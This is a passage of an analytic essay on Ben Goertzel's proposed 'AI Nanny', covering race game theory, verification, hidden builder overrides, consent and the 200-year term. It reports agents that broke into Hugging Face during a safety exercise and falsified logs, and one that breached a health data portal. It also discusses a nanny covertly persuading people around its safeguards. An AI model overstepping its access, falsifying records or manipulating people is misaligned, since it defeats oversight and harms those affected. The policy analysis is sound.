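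They also pointed out that the advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence by taking away the other side's ability to strike back. This is a problem for Goertzel, whose nanny is only mildly superhuman. If it could disarm a nuclear power, the nuclear powers would have a reason to destroy it before anyone switched it on. If it couldn't, they could threaten to retaliate when its owner tried to take over their infrastructure. The owner could avoid this only if the nanny seemed harmless until it took control, which would mean fooling several intelligence services for as long as it took to build.

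Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reached a similar conclusion in their policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. According to Outlook Business, they objected that a Manhattan Project assumes "rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" when they might instead act to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the same objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to build superintelligence first. He seemed to assume that China wouldn't start a preventive war, and that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. The paper calls this "a tall order".

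If one state installed a nanny, its rivals and its own citizens would have only the state's promise that the machine would serve everybody and give up control after 200 years. Katzke and Futerman argued that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. A nanny would pose the same danger unless its builders had really given up the power to command it.

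All this suggests that a state installing a nanny alone could start the kind of catastrophe the nanny is meant to prevent. A state with a very long lead over inattentive rivals might avoid this, but that was easier to imagine in 2011 than in 2026, when the presidents of the United States and China discuss AI at their summits.

### Why a rival would join

The cooperative route is more attractive, but it conflicts with Goertzel's reason for rejecting relinquishment earlier in the same article, which was that China and Russia would treat an American halt as "a fantastic economic and political opportunity". It is unclear why countries so keen to get ahead would agree to a nanny that stops anybody from doing so.

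A government that would exploit a rival's halt could still prefer a shared nanny to a race, though Goertzel doesn't discuss this. If the United States stops alone, others can take the lead. Under a nanny shared by every country, nobody can take the lead, and a country that might have lost the race no longer has to fear losing it.

A simple game shows when this answer works. Two powers each decide whether to join a shared nanny project or race to build their own superintelligence. The numbers measure how good one power expects each result to be for itself, and the game is the same for the other power.

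| | The other joins | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Join** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose that racing alone pays 3. If each power expects the other to join, each gets 4 by joining and only 3 by racing, so neither has a reason to change its mind. But if each expects the other to race, each gets 2 by racing and nothing by joining, so the race is stable too. Let p be the chance, in one power's opinion, that the other will join. Joining is better when

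4p > 3p + 2(1 − p),

which means when p is more than two thirds. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because both powers want the same outcome and the obstacle is doubt about each other.

Now suppose that a power that races alone gets 5. Each power then does better by racing, whether the other joins or races. Trust doesn't help, because trusting the other side to join only makes cheating more tempting. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both powers end up with 2 although they could have had 4 if both had joined.

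Goertzel's remark about China and Russia seems to describe a prisoner's dilemma. He can consistently expect the powers to break an agreement to halt but keep one to build a nanny if each values the nanny more than a halt. A halt gives up the benefits of AI, whereas a nanny would help end disease and scarcity. Suppose each power values a halt by both at 3, a shared nanny at 4, and racing alone at 3.5. Each would then break an agreement to halt but keep an agreement to build the nanny. If each valued racing alone at 5, it would break both agreements.

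A nanny has another advantage over a treaty. Katzke and Futerman doubted that any realistic commitment between states could change their choices when survival was at stake. A working nanny would be an unusually strong commitment, because it would stop either power from racing even if that power still wanted to. The temptation to cheat would then matter only until the nanny was running. But that might take a couple of decades, and in that time each power would learn things from the shared project that would help it race.

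Giving both sides a 4 also leaves out the argument over what the nanny would do. One reader of the 2011 article asked how anybody could get the world to agree on definitions of good and bad. If the nanny's goals suited one power better, that power might get 6 from joining and the other only 2. The other power would then do no better than in an ordinary race, and it would have good reason to race while its rival cooperated. The two governments would have to settle the nanny's goals before it started, because its designers want it to resist later changes to them.

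It is also hard to trust several partners at once. If five powers have to join and each is 90 per cent sure that any given partner will, the chance that all four of its partners join is 0.9⁴, or just under 66 per cent. If one racer is enough to ruin the project, that is slightly less than the two thirds needed in the trust dilemma.

### What would change the payoffs

Whether the powers face a trust dilemma, in which each side does best to cooperate if the other does, depends mostly on how they compare the prize with the danger. Katzke and Futerman argued that a race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma because it could bring war, loss of control or the collapse of a state's own political system. Their illustrative payoffs, read in the way that fits their definition, are 10 each if both sides cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 2 for a side that defects alone while the other gets 0.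 With these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile if the other side has more than a one in nine chance of cooperating. Governments need less trust in each other when the gap between the payoffs of peace and racing is bigger.

Those figures illustrate the conclusion but can't establish it. Leaders might also value victory more than their citizens would, since the leaders would hold the power.

In the unreviewed preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a front-runner state and a laggard state that each choose to race or pause. A race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they drew from surveys of AI researchers. The payoffs, and therefore the result, depend on the gap between the two states, the advantage of winning, how bad losing control would be, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

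Roussel and colleagues found four kinds of situation. If losing control would be harmful enough, both states pause without needing to trust each other. If it would be less harmful, they may face a trust dilemma. If it would be less harmful still, they may both race, most likely when they are nearly level. In the fourth situation, the leading state is worried and pauses, but the trailing state sees a chance to overtake and carries on. They concluded that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, although they thought there was only limited room for one at present.

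This gives some support to Goertzel's prediction that cooperation will probably be "a lot easier to come by" once the risks become apparent to leaders. Suppose that winning the race safely is worth 6 and that losing control costs C. With a 15 per cent risk, racing alone pays

0.85 × 6 − 0.15 × C = 5.1 − 0.15C.

If the other payoffs stay the same, this falls below 4 once C exceeds about 7.3. Leaders would therefore stop wanting to cheat if they thought losing control was somewhat worse than winning was good.

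But an AI that alarms leaders is usually also impressive, so the same demonstration may convince them that the prize is bigger than they had thought. If they now value a safe win at 10, C has to exceed 30 before racing alone is worth less than 4. Roussel and colleagues also found that greater certainty about building superintelligence encourages racing. When neither side is sure that a sprint can succeed, each has more reason to pause. Visible progress reveals the danger, but it also removes that doubt.

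Even a government that understands the danger of superintelligence may build it. Katzke and Futerman described an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government thinks Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, it builds its own. Better evidence of danger would stop it only by raising the estimated risk of losing control above 20 per cent, or by making it more confident that China would stop too.

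### What inspectors could check

Verification can help both with doubt and with temptation. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch a power that races secretly, early enough for the other to resume racing. If they catch it, both powers race and the cheat gets 2. If they don't, it gets the full 5. Cheating on a partner that keeps its word then pays, on average,

5(1 − d) + 2d = 5 − 3d.

Joining yields 4, so the agreement becomes stable when d, the chance of detecting cheating, is more than one third. Inspectors therefore don't have to be particularly good. Better inspection also protects the honest side, which gets 2 instead of nothing when it discovers the other is cheating. With d at 90 per cent, a power should join even if it thinks there is only about an 11 per cent chance that the other will keep its word.

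Katzke and Futerman were optimistic that an agreement not to build superintelligence could be verified. Governments can observe the construction of enormous data centres from a distance. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips could provide further evidence, though verification would be harder if developers learned to train superintelligence on smaller or scattered clusters. According to research they cited by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, the usual obstacle to arms control is that an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggested that this problem is smallest when the military form of a technology is easy to tell from the civilian one and isn't integrated into the rest of society. Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence project met both conditions until it was completed.

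A nanny meets neither condition. It is designed to be connected to cameras, cars, factories and homes, so a government that admits one exposes almost everything it might want to hide. Inspectors would also find the two decades of construction hard to check. Inspectors enforcing a ban can treat any sufficiently large AGI project as a violation, but those overseeing a nanny project would have to distinguish permitted AGI research from research that a country planned to take home and use in a race. The governments would also have to establish whom the finished machine obeyed, which they could not do by counting data centres.

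### Trusting the builders

One of Goertzel's critics asked how anybody could trust the builders not to include a secret override that would make the nanny obey only them. Goertzel admitted that this was possible but thought the builders would have good reasons not to do it. If others suspected them of it, some would probably capture and torture them to get the password. He added that developing the nanny through "an open, international, democratic community and process" would make the problem less likely.

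The threat of torture is a poor safeguard. It might deter builders while the nanny is unfinished, but once the override works, they can order the nanny to protect them. And because the torturers act on suspicion, a builder who left out the override could be in as much danger as one who included it, and would have no password to hand over.

Opening the design to inspection is a much better answer. Suppose ten teams from rival countries examine it, and each has an even chance of finding a hidden override. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Rival countries make good inspectors because each would be eager to expose the others. The calculation assumes that inspectors can understand the machine by examining it, which was reasonable for a system with explicitly written goals, such as OpenCog. If the nanny is a trained neural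 network, all ten teams may rely on the same imperfect methods and miss the same override.

Another reader doubted that the project would be open. He expected the elite to develop AI for its own purposes, and thought that even a world government wouldn't produce a "democratic and open military industrial intelligence complex". This is cynical, but governments do tend to be secretive about anything with great military value.

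The participating governments might also want an override for honest reasons. Goertzel's "Oops" concedes that nobody could undo a fatal mistake discovered after the nanny had started, and a shared override would let the governments undo it. But if five governments each hold a key and correcting the nanny takes all five, any one of them can veto the correction of a disastrous fault. If three keys are enough, any three governments can take command of the nanny and use it to control the other two. There may be a tolerable compromise, but the governments would know that they were negotiating over control of the world.

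### Rivals outside the project

Readers of the article also thought a nanny would come too late. The reader who expected several competing AGIs to emerge at about the same time called the race between them and the nanny "a real coin toss". Another thought the technology would probably appear in several places at once, some of them secret. Two were reminded of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and takes over the world.

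Cooperation between the great powers would reduce this danger by removing the best-funded competitors, but companies, smaller states and people who left the project could still compete. Suppose these outsiders together have a 5 per cent chance each year of finishing an uncontrolled AGI. Over the 20 years it might take to build the nanny, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would still be about 18 per cent.

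So the participating governments would need to stop everybody else from building an AGI while they built theirs, which would require the kind of enforceable halt that Aguirre proposed. Goertzel argued for a nanny partly because he thought people couldn't stop dangerous technology on their own. Yet his cooperative route works only if they can stop at least dangerous AI for about two decades. If they did, the nanny would still be useful against engineered diseases and for the rest of the two centuries, but its supporters could no longer say that a halt was unrealistic.

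A reader who had watched a video about OpenCog asked how Goertzel could run an open-source AGI project and still expect a single central institution to keep control of the technology. "The genie is out of the bottle," the reader wrote. He expected some kind of singleton, a single power in control of the world, to emerge anyway, and thought there was no time for a bureaucratic solution.

Goertzel's article does not answer this strong objection. Publishing the design helps rival countries check for an override, but it also lets anyone copy the design and delete the inhibitions. The scarcity of the necessary computers might delay copyists. Showing the design only to inspectors from every participating government would probably be the best compromise, but it is much less open and democratic than the process Goertzel had in mind.

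It could also be hard to persuade China to accept secrecy. In 2026 Xi Jinping urged countries to use open-source AI and proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He wanted to help developing countries strengthen their own AI capabilities, but a rival to the nanny could emerge from any country with a capable open model.

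### Greater unity, in fits and starts

Goertzel had two reasons for optimism about cooperation. One was that the world was "clearly moving in the direction of greater international unity, albeit in fits and starts". He offered no figures and referred readers to *Multis and Monos*, a book by de Garis about the emergence of world government. The claim is hard to refute because "in fits and starts" allows for any setback.

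Fifteen years later, the two leading AI powers disagreed even on whether the world should have common rules. Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," The Daily Jagran reported. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Good had once imagined the United Nations controlling the only ultraintelligent machine, but the spokesman did not offer to put Chinese AI under anyone else's control.

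Goertzel's other argument, that leaders would cooperate once they saw the danger, has held up better. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a dialogue between their governments on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said it would set up a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. One reason for concern was Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had withheld from the public so that hackers couldn't exploit it. Goertzel had worried about clever young scientists joining terrorists, and the two governments evidently had a similar fear.

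The danger became more visible over the following months. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. When Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a safety channel through which each government could warn the other about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit still ended "without a formal AI agreement". Officials had not yet defined the channel's details when the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos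 EUA*.

A warning channel is useful, but it only shares information and leaves each government in charge of its own systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set one up, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one government tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He said the United States was ahead in AI but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing is hardest to stop when the gap is small.

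The governments did plan to go further than warnings. In November Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That could slowly build the trust needed to join a shared project. But Washington was still trying to beat China at AI, since it meant to keep restricting the sale of advanced AI chips to China, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the dispute over chips as unresolved.

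The main principle the two presidents agreed on is a bad sign for the nanny. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi said that AI should remain under human control. Goertzel's nanny would act on its own judgement, with the power to stop governments as well as laboratories. Leaders who take this principle seriously might never consent to being supervised by an AI, even if they cooperated much more closely on AI.

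### Slowing down and banning

In 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also called for the industry to pace its work, as Miotti noted in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. The companies would have to slow down together, since one that slowed down alone would fall behind the others.

Even if every company agreed to slow down and kept its word, each would still control its own AI. Such an agreement is also easier to reverse than an AI Nanny, which is presumably part of the agreement's appeal.

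In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Roussel and colleagues, as well as Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Miotti. Goertzel wanted a similar delay in 2012, until humanity understood how to proceed, but he would have had a machine enforce it rather than people.

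Legislators took up the idea in September 2026. Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the American bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After the Republicans lost ground in the November elections, Sanders called on what he described as the new Democratic majority to pass a ban, Common Dreams reported. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wanted the United States to stop training new frontier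 models immediately and negotiate a deal with China to make the halt international.

These campaigns support Goertzel's view that visible danger makes people more willing to restrain technology, but they also count against his nanny. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that a summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A mildly superhuman nanny would meet that definition, and its American builders could face up to 20 years in prison.

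The campaigners are no keener on a world authority run by people. Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants countries to make agreements and use the West's control of advanced chips to verify compliance. "That does not mean a global regulator," he wrote. He proposes a coalition of strong countries that would ban superintelligence at home and use "credible deterrence" to keep anyone else from building it. Such a coalition would combine Goertzel's two routes, since its members would cooperate and impose the result on everybody else. Goertzel's cooperative route would do the same, because it needs only "the world's most powerful governments", and most countries would have to live under a nanny that a few others had designed.

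## Freedom, consent and the 200-year limit

Whichever governments built it, nearly everybody would live under a nanny that other people had chosen. Most of the people who objected to this on moral grounds were transhumanists, who had hoped that technology would make them freer. Goertzel partly agreed with them. In the 2011 article, he described himself as a rebel who hated "bosses and bureaucracies and anything else that restricts my freedom". He accepted the complaint that the nanny was odious, but replied that government was odious too.

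### The comparison with government

Goertzel said he wasn't a political anarchist because he suspected that without governments, gangs of armed thugs would run the world, and that their control would be even less pleasant than that of the US Army or the Chinese Communist Party. He was sure that people could govern themselves much better than any country does, but he thought human nature made some kind of government necessary. He saw the AI Nanny the same way, as offensive but necessary. He added that he wouldn't have written the article at 22, but by 44 he had more or less accepted that the universe wouldn't conform to his ideals.

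The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks it is always wrong to rule people without their consent. Hardly anyone has consented to their government, yet most people accept that the police may stop a man from building a bomb, whether or not he voted for the law. If they are right, the nanny would do nothing wrong merely by stopping him without his consent.

But the need for some government doesn't justify any particular one. Goertzel quoted Winston Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government except for all the others, but Churchill was defending a system whose voters had removed him from office in 1945. The nanny would face no elections, no court could overrule it, and people who disliked it would have no other country to move to. A nanny with its own robots also wouldn't depend, as even a dictator does, on soldiers and clerks who sometimes refuse orders.

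The power to remove a bad government matters most when people can't be sure of choosing a good one. Suppose that one new government in five turns out badly, and that voters keep the good ones and replace the bad ones after five years. On average, they will have 15 months of bad government before they find a good one. If the nanny also has a one in five chance of turning out badly, but nobody can remove it for 200 years, the average is 40 years of bad rule. To do as well as the voters, its builders would have to reduce the chance of a bad nanny to about 0.6 per cent.

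Goertzel could reply that a nanny people can dismiss would protect them much less. If they voted on it every 20 years, they would hold nine votes before the end of the 200-year term. With a 5 per cent chance of dismissal each time, there would be a 37 per cent chance that they dismissed it early, perhaps out of overconfidence just before they needed it. Many democracies make their constitutions hard to amend because of a similar worry, but they rarely make them impossible to amend for 200 years.

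### Children without parents

Goertzel wrote that he had chosen the nanny metaphor carefully. But real nannies work for parents, who choose them, set their rules and can dismiss them. Humanity has no parents, so it would have to hire the nanny itself, with no way to dismiss it. One reader also found the metaphor odd, asking what sort of nanny would have to follow rules set by its children. The reader preferred to build an intelligent being without specific rules and simply ask it to help. That would make the relationship more consistent, but it would remove every protection people have against the nanny.

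The metaphor also fails at the end of the nanny's term. Grown children run their own lives, but under the 2011 design the nanny hands control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel hoped that by then some people would be merging with such minds, and that others could stay as they were if they preferred. Those who stayed as they were would pass from one guardian to another, however much they had learned in the meantime.

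Somebody also has to decide when humanity has grown up. For children, the law mostly goes by age, and the number is somewhat arbitrary, as Goertzel said of his 200 years. With a fixed number, nobody has to judge each child's maturity, and a guardian who enjoys being in charge can't keep delaying the date. But lawmakers can set an age because people have watched many children grow up, and nobody has watched a civilisation do it. Children also grow up partly by practising, and people who had left every dangerous technology to the nanny for two centuries would have had very little practice at controlling one.

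Geoffrey Hinton used a similar metaphor at a technology conference in Las Vegas in 2025. He suggested that a superintelligent AI could control people as easily as an adult controls a three-year-old with sweets, and that humanity therefore needed "AI mothers". Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, objected that this was a dated idea of motherhood held by privileged men, and that people needed governance and accountability instead. Her second point also applies to Goertzel, because calling a ruler a mother or a nanny suggests that it will be kind but doesn't explain what people could do if it weren't.

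### Patriarchs and global brains

One reader of Goertzel's article linked to a longer criticism of the nanny and summed it up as "dreams of superhuman patriarchs legitimate the existing structures of oppression." The complaint seems to be that people who imagine a benevolent superhuman ruler solving their problems will more readily accept the much less benevolent rulers they already have.

Goertzel's defence lends this some support, because he compares the nanny with armies and ruling parties that people already put up with. Anyone who thinks those institutions are unjust could take the comparison as a reason to reject the nanny too. In *Is That a Singularity in Your Pocket*, an anarchist essay about the singularity in general, Phoenix Insurgent asked whether social change would be possible in a world dominated by all-knowing AI, or whether an elite could track everything and prevent any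 opposition. The nanny isn't meant to serve an elite. But under surveillance, a small group planning to overthrow an unjust government would look very much like any other conspiracy, and the nanny's goals include no exception for such a group.

But the critic may underestimate how much the nanny would change. Much oppression works through scarcity, as when people obey an employer or a landlord because they need food and somewhere to live. A nanny that ended this scarcity would take away much of the power that employers and landlords hold. It might leave the world's political rulers in place and still change the economy more radically than most revolutionaries would.

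Transhumanists can also object on the nanny's behalf. In *Anarchy and Transhumanism*, Gillis (2020) described a way of thinking that privileges a static humanity and enslaves non-human minds to serve it as "profoundly un-transhumanist". Goertzel's proposal fits this description fairly well, since the nanny would hold back the enhancement of human minds, and inhibitions built into it would hold back its own. Goertzel could reply that humanity would stay as it is only for a time, and that the nanny would want to do its job because its goals would be its own. The second reply is uncomfortable because one could say the same of a servant whose masters raised him to love serving them.

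People who value freedom can also take the danger seriously. IEET published a speech from a 2015 conference in Oakland in which the speaker said that greater freedom had brought greater destructive capacity, and imagined a hobbyist in Seattle making an apocalyptic virus with an RNA printer in her garage. Goertzel's fear is very similar, and the disagreement is about what to do.

Several readers wanted to connect human minds instead of building a mind to supervise them. One asked what better way there was to develop an "ethical nanny" than to draw on everybody online, and noted that even the Pope could take part. Human Iterations' *Transhumanism Implies Anarchism* (2017) makes a similar proposal without mentioning the nanny. It argues that the greatest computing power on the planet is locked up in the minds of people in slums, favelas and shantytowns, and that humanity could free those minds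 and connect them better without waiting for AI.

A commenter on Goertzel's article discussed the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's worry that a mass of anonymous, connected people can turn into a mean mob, and replied that in a large enough collective the mobs would cancel out. This can happen if people make their mistakes independently. If 1,001 people each have a 51 per cent chance of being right about something, the majority is right about 74 per cent of the time, and with a million people it is almost certain to be right. But networks make people less independent as well as better informed, and if a million people all copy their opinion from the same popular source, they are right no more often than that source.

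A global brain also could not physically intervene. It might notice the hobbyist's garage, but somebody would have to go there and stop her. In the same comment, the commenter conceded that the world would still need a central authority to deal with catastrophes and existential risks.

The reader who wanted transparency and abundance in place of a nanny expected that a few people would still be dangerous when everybody had enough. The reader suggested that new technology could identify people with mental illnesses and heal them before they became a threat, perhaps from birth, perhaps with portable brain scans or by removing the traits from their genes. The reader also mentioned a darker option, which was to give people food and shelter and wire their brains for permanent ecstasy to keep them out of the way while others prepared the singularity. Either measure would interfere with people more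 deeply than a nanny that locked laboratory doors, so doing without a nanny wouldn't necessarily leave people freer.

A reader who liked Goertzel's idea compared the nanny to a prosthesis, arguing that people have some mental disabilities and so could make a tool that warned them when they were getting careless. An AI that only gave warnings wouldn't take away anyone's freedom, but the terrorists and reckless scientists Goertzel was worried about would surely ignore it.

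### What a strong majority would oppose

The closest thing to consent in Goertzel's design is the strong inhibition against actions with results that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. This is much weaker than consent. People with no opinion count in the nanny's favour, because they aren't opposed. If 40 per cent of humanity opposed an action, 10 per cent supported it and the rest had no opinion, the nanny could go ahead. If a strong majority meant two thirds, it could go ahead even if more than five billion people opposed the action.

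The rule gives minorities almost no protection. Suppose a religious community of ten million people, about one eighth of 1 per cent of humanity, refuses modern medicine. The nanny's mandate covers death only when it is involuntary, but it covers all disease, whether or not the patient wants a cure, so the nanny has a reason to treat these people by force. Their unanimous opposition would make no difference unless several billion outsiders took their side. Constitutions usually address this by giving individuals rights that hold even against a majority. Goertzel could have added such rights to the list, although people would then have had to agree on them.

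Because the inhibition applies to one action at a time, it might not even protect the majority. Suppose the nanny is considering ten restrictions, and each would take 10 units of well-being from a different tenth of humanity and give everyone else 1 unit. Nine people in ten gain from each restriction, so the nanny can impose them all. Everybody then loses 10 units once and gains 1 unit nine times, ending up 1 unit worse off, so all of humanity would have opposed the ten restrictions as a package. The nanny could avoid this by evaluating actions in groups, but its builders would have to tell it which actions to group.

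The rule is stricter than ordinary democracy only on secrecy. Voters can punish a government only for what they find out, whereas the nanny must consider what people would think if they knew, so it can't escape the rule by hiding its actions. But the nanny itself predicts what people would think, and nobody can check a prediction about a vote that never takes place. This makes the rule more like a conscience than a form of consent, because consent requires people to at least say yes.

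The nanny could often do better by asking people. It could describe a secret operation to 1,000 people chosen at random, whose answers would usually be within about 3 percentage points of the world's. It could later publish what it had done and hold a full vote, so that people could see how well it had predicted their opinions. This wouldn't work in an emergency that left no time to ask anyone, and some of the 1,000 might reveal the secret. But it would give people a record to judge the nanny by, which the 2011 design doesn't require.

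Asking people helps less if the nanny has already changed their minds. Goertzel's nanny would control teacher robots and have access to the world's online systems. If 70 per cent of people opposed a plan and the threshold for blocking it was two thirds, the nanny would only have to win over a little more than 3 per cent of humanity, or about 270 million people. For a machine that chooses whatever action best achieves its goals, persuading them might be easier than giving up the plan. The builders could argue that a strong majority would oppose secret persuasion if they knew about it in advance. That is probably right, but it doesn't cover the open, gradual influence that a nanny would inevitably have by teaching children.

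Goertzel told readers who disliked the nanny that they "may enjoy it tremendously when it comes to pass". Perhaps they would, but that wouldn't show they had been right to accept it, since the nanny would have helped to form their tastes. This matters more as time passes, because at about 130 million births a year, 26 billion people would be born during the nanny's 200 years. Even if nobody alive at the start had died, about three quarters of the people alive at the end would have had no say in whether to switch it on.

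Nothing in the design tests whether people accept the nanny before it is switched on. The inhibition restrains the nanny only once it exists, so its builders could switch it on against nearly everybody's wishes. But taking control of the world is an action, and if a strong majority opposed it, a nanny that followed its instructions would have a strong reason not to begin. A later majority could argue in the same way that the nanny should stop, although it might answer that staying in power isn't a new action. The inhibition is the most promising basis on Goertzel's list for a right to remove the nanny, but a builder who wanted such a right would do better to state it explicitly.

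### An answer after 20 years

Goertzel chose 200 years "for convenience of discussion" and gave no reason for that length. The right length depends on how quickly people are likely to learn how to launch a singularity safely, and how likely the nanny is to go wrong in the meantime. Suppose that people have a 2 per cent chance each year of learning this, and that the nanny has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of failing disastrously. Extending the term from 100 to 200 years would raise the chance of success from 87 to 98 per cent, and the chance of a disaster from about 10 to 18 per cent. Whether the extra century is worthwhile depends on how bad the disaster would be.

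One of Goertzel's critics asked what would happen if people found the answer after only 20 years and then had to wait another 180 for the real singularity. Goertzel accepted that they would have to wait and recommended a little patience, provided that the nanny was working well. He didn't need to accept this, since "within 200 years" permits an earlier handover.

About 60 million people now die each year. If a superintelligence could be launched in the twentieth year but was delayed until the 200th, 10.8 billion people would die in between at that rate, and the superintelligence might have saved most of them. The mandate to end involuntary death is meant to prevent this, and how well it does so depends on how fast the nanny works. If deaths fell steadily from 60 million a year to none over the first 30 years of the delay, 900 million people would die, about a twelfth of the original figure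 but still far more than in any war. Goertzel's claim that "we're not going to die in the interim" would hold only if the nanny had ended involuntary death before the superintelligence could be launched.

It might also never finish, because a machine that is only somewhat smarter than people and can't rapidly improve itself may not be able to end ageing. One reader of the article saw the nanny as a quick, limited way to gain time. The same reader warned other transhumanists that ageing, heart disease and cancer would kill them long before any of their grand schemes succeeded. A nanny that couldn't cure ageing would give humanity more time without giving that reader any more.

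Bostrom has looked at the cost of waiting from two moral positions, with very different results. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered only the interests of people who already exist. He compared the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, and found that even a high probability of catastrophe was often worth accepting. It is easy to see how this can happen. Let r be the chance that superintelligence kills everybody. If a woman would live 40 more years without it and 1,000 more years if it went well, launching it increases her life expectancy when

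(1 − r) × 1,000 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 96 per cent.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on the patient's condition being fatal, and the nanny is supposed to cure it. Suppose it does, giving her 1,000 more years even without a singularity, and that each year is worth 1 under the nanny and 2 after a successful singularity. An immediate, successful singularity would then be worth 2,000 to her. Waiting 180 years would lose her 180, or 9 per cent of that total. She should therefore wait if an immediate launch has more than a 9 per cent chance of killing her and waiting would remove that risk. With a working nanny, she has reason to be much more careful than Bostrom's patient.

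Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes Bostrom's view that in many cases the best strategy would be to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Goertzel also wanted to build an AGI first and then wait. Bostrom's pause would be short because people would keep dying during it, but Goertzel wanted the nanny to prevent those deaths so that the wait could be long.

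In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that the support for accelerating AI in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was abhorrent in the present circumstances. Häggström was 58, and his own stake was whether an AI would kill him before he reached 65. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he warned readers that he had left out the impersonal point of view, which counts people who don't exist yet. Its goal would be to minimise the risk to humanity's whole future.

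Bostrom had taken that point of view more than 20 years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the accessible universe, so every year of delay means a huge loss. But he concluded that utilitarians should try to make such technology safe rather than develop it quickly. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now often use the phrase for the loss if humanity never spreads through space, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from starting late.

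If the good future would last a billion years, reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. People who accept this reasoning should hardly mind waiting another 180 years, provided that waiting is safe.

If the chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent a year, the nanny has about a 2 per cent chance of failing in its first 20 years and a 16.5 per cent chance of failing in the next 180. The later risk is worse than the 9 per cent that the woman with 1,000 years ahead of her loses by waiting, and for those who care about the next billion years it is a catastrophe. From either position, the main drawback of waiting is the risk that the machine goes wrong during those extra 180 years. Goertzel doesn't discuss this risk, and recommends patience on the condition that the nanny is working well.

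There is still a reason to make people wait. A proof that looks convincing in the twentieth year may contain a mistake, and the people who discovered the proof will be eager to use it. If they could persuade the nanny to hand over early, a clever group with a bad design might do so too. A fixed date would prevent this. But checking a design for 20 or 30 years would catch most mistakes that people can find, and it is hard to believe they would need the full 180 years left.

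### If nobody finds the answer

Goertzel suggested restarting the nanny if the 200 years passed without an answer. It could run for another couple of centuries, or with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control if people or the nanny had thought of one by then.

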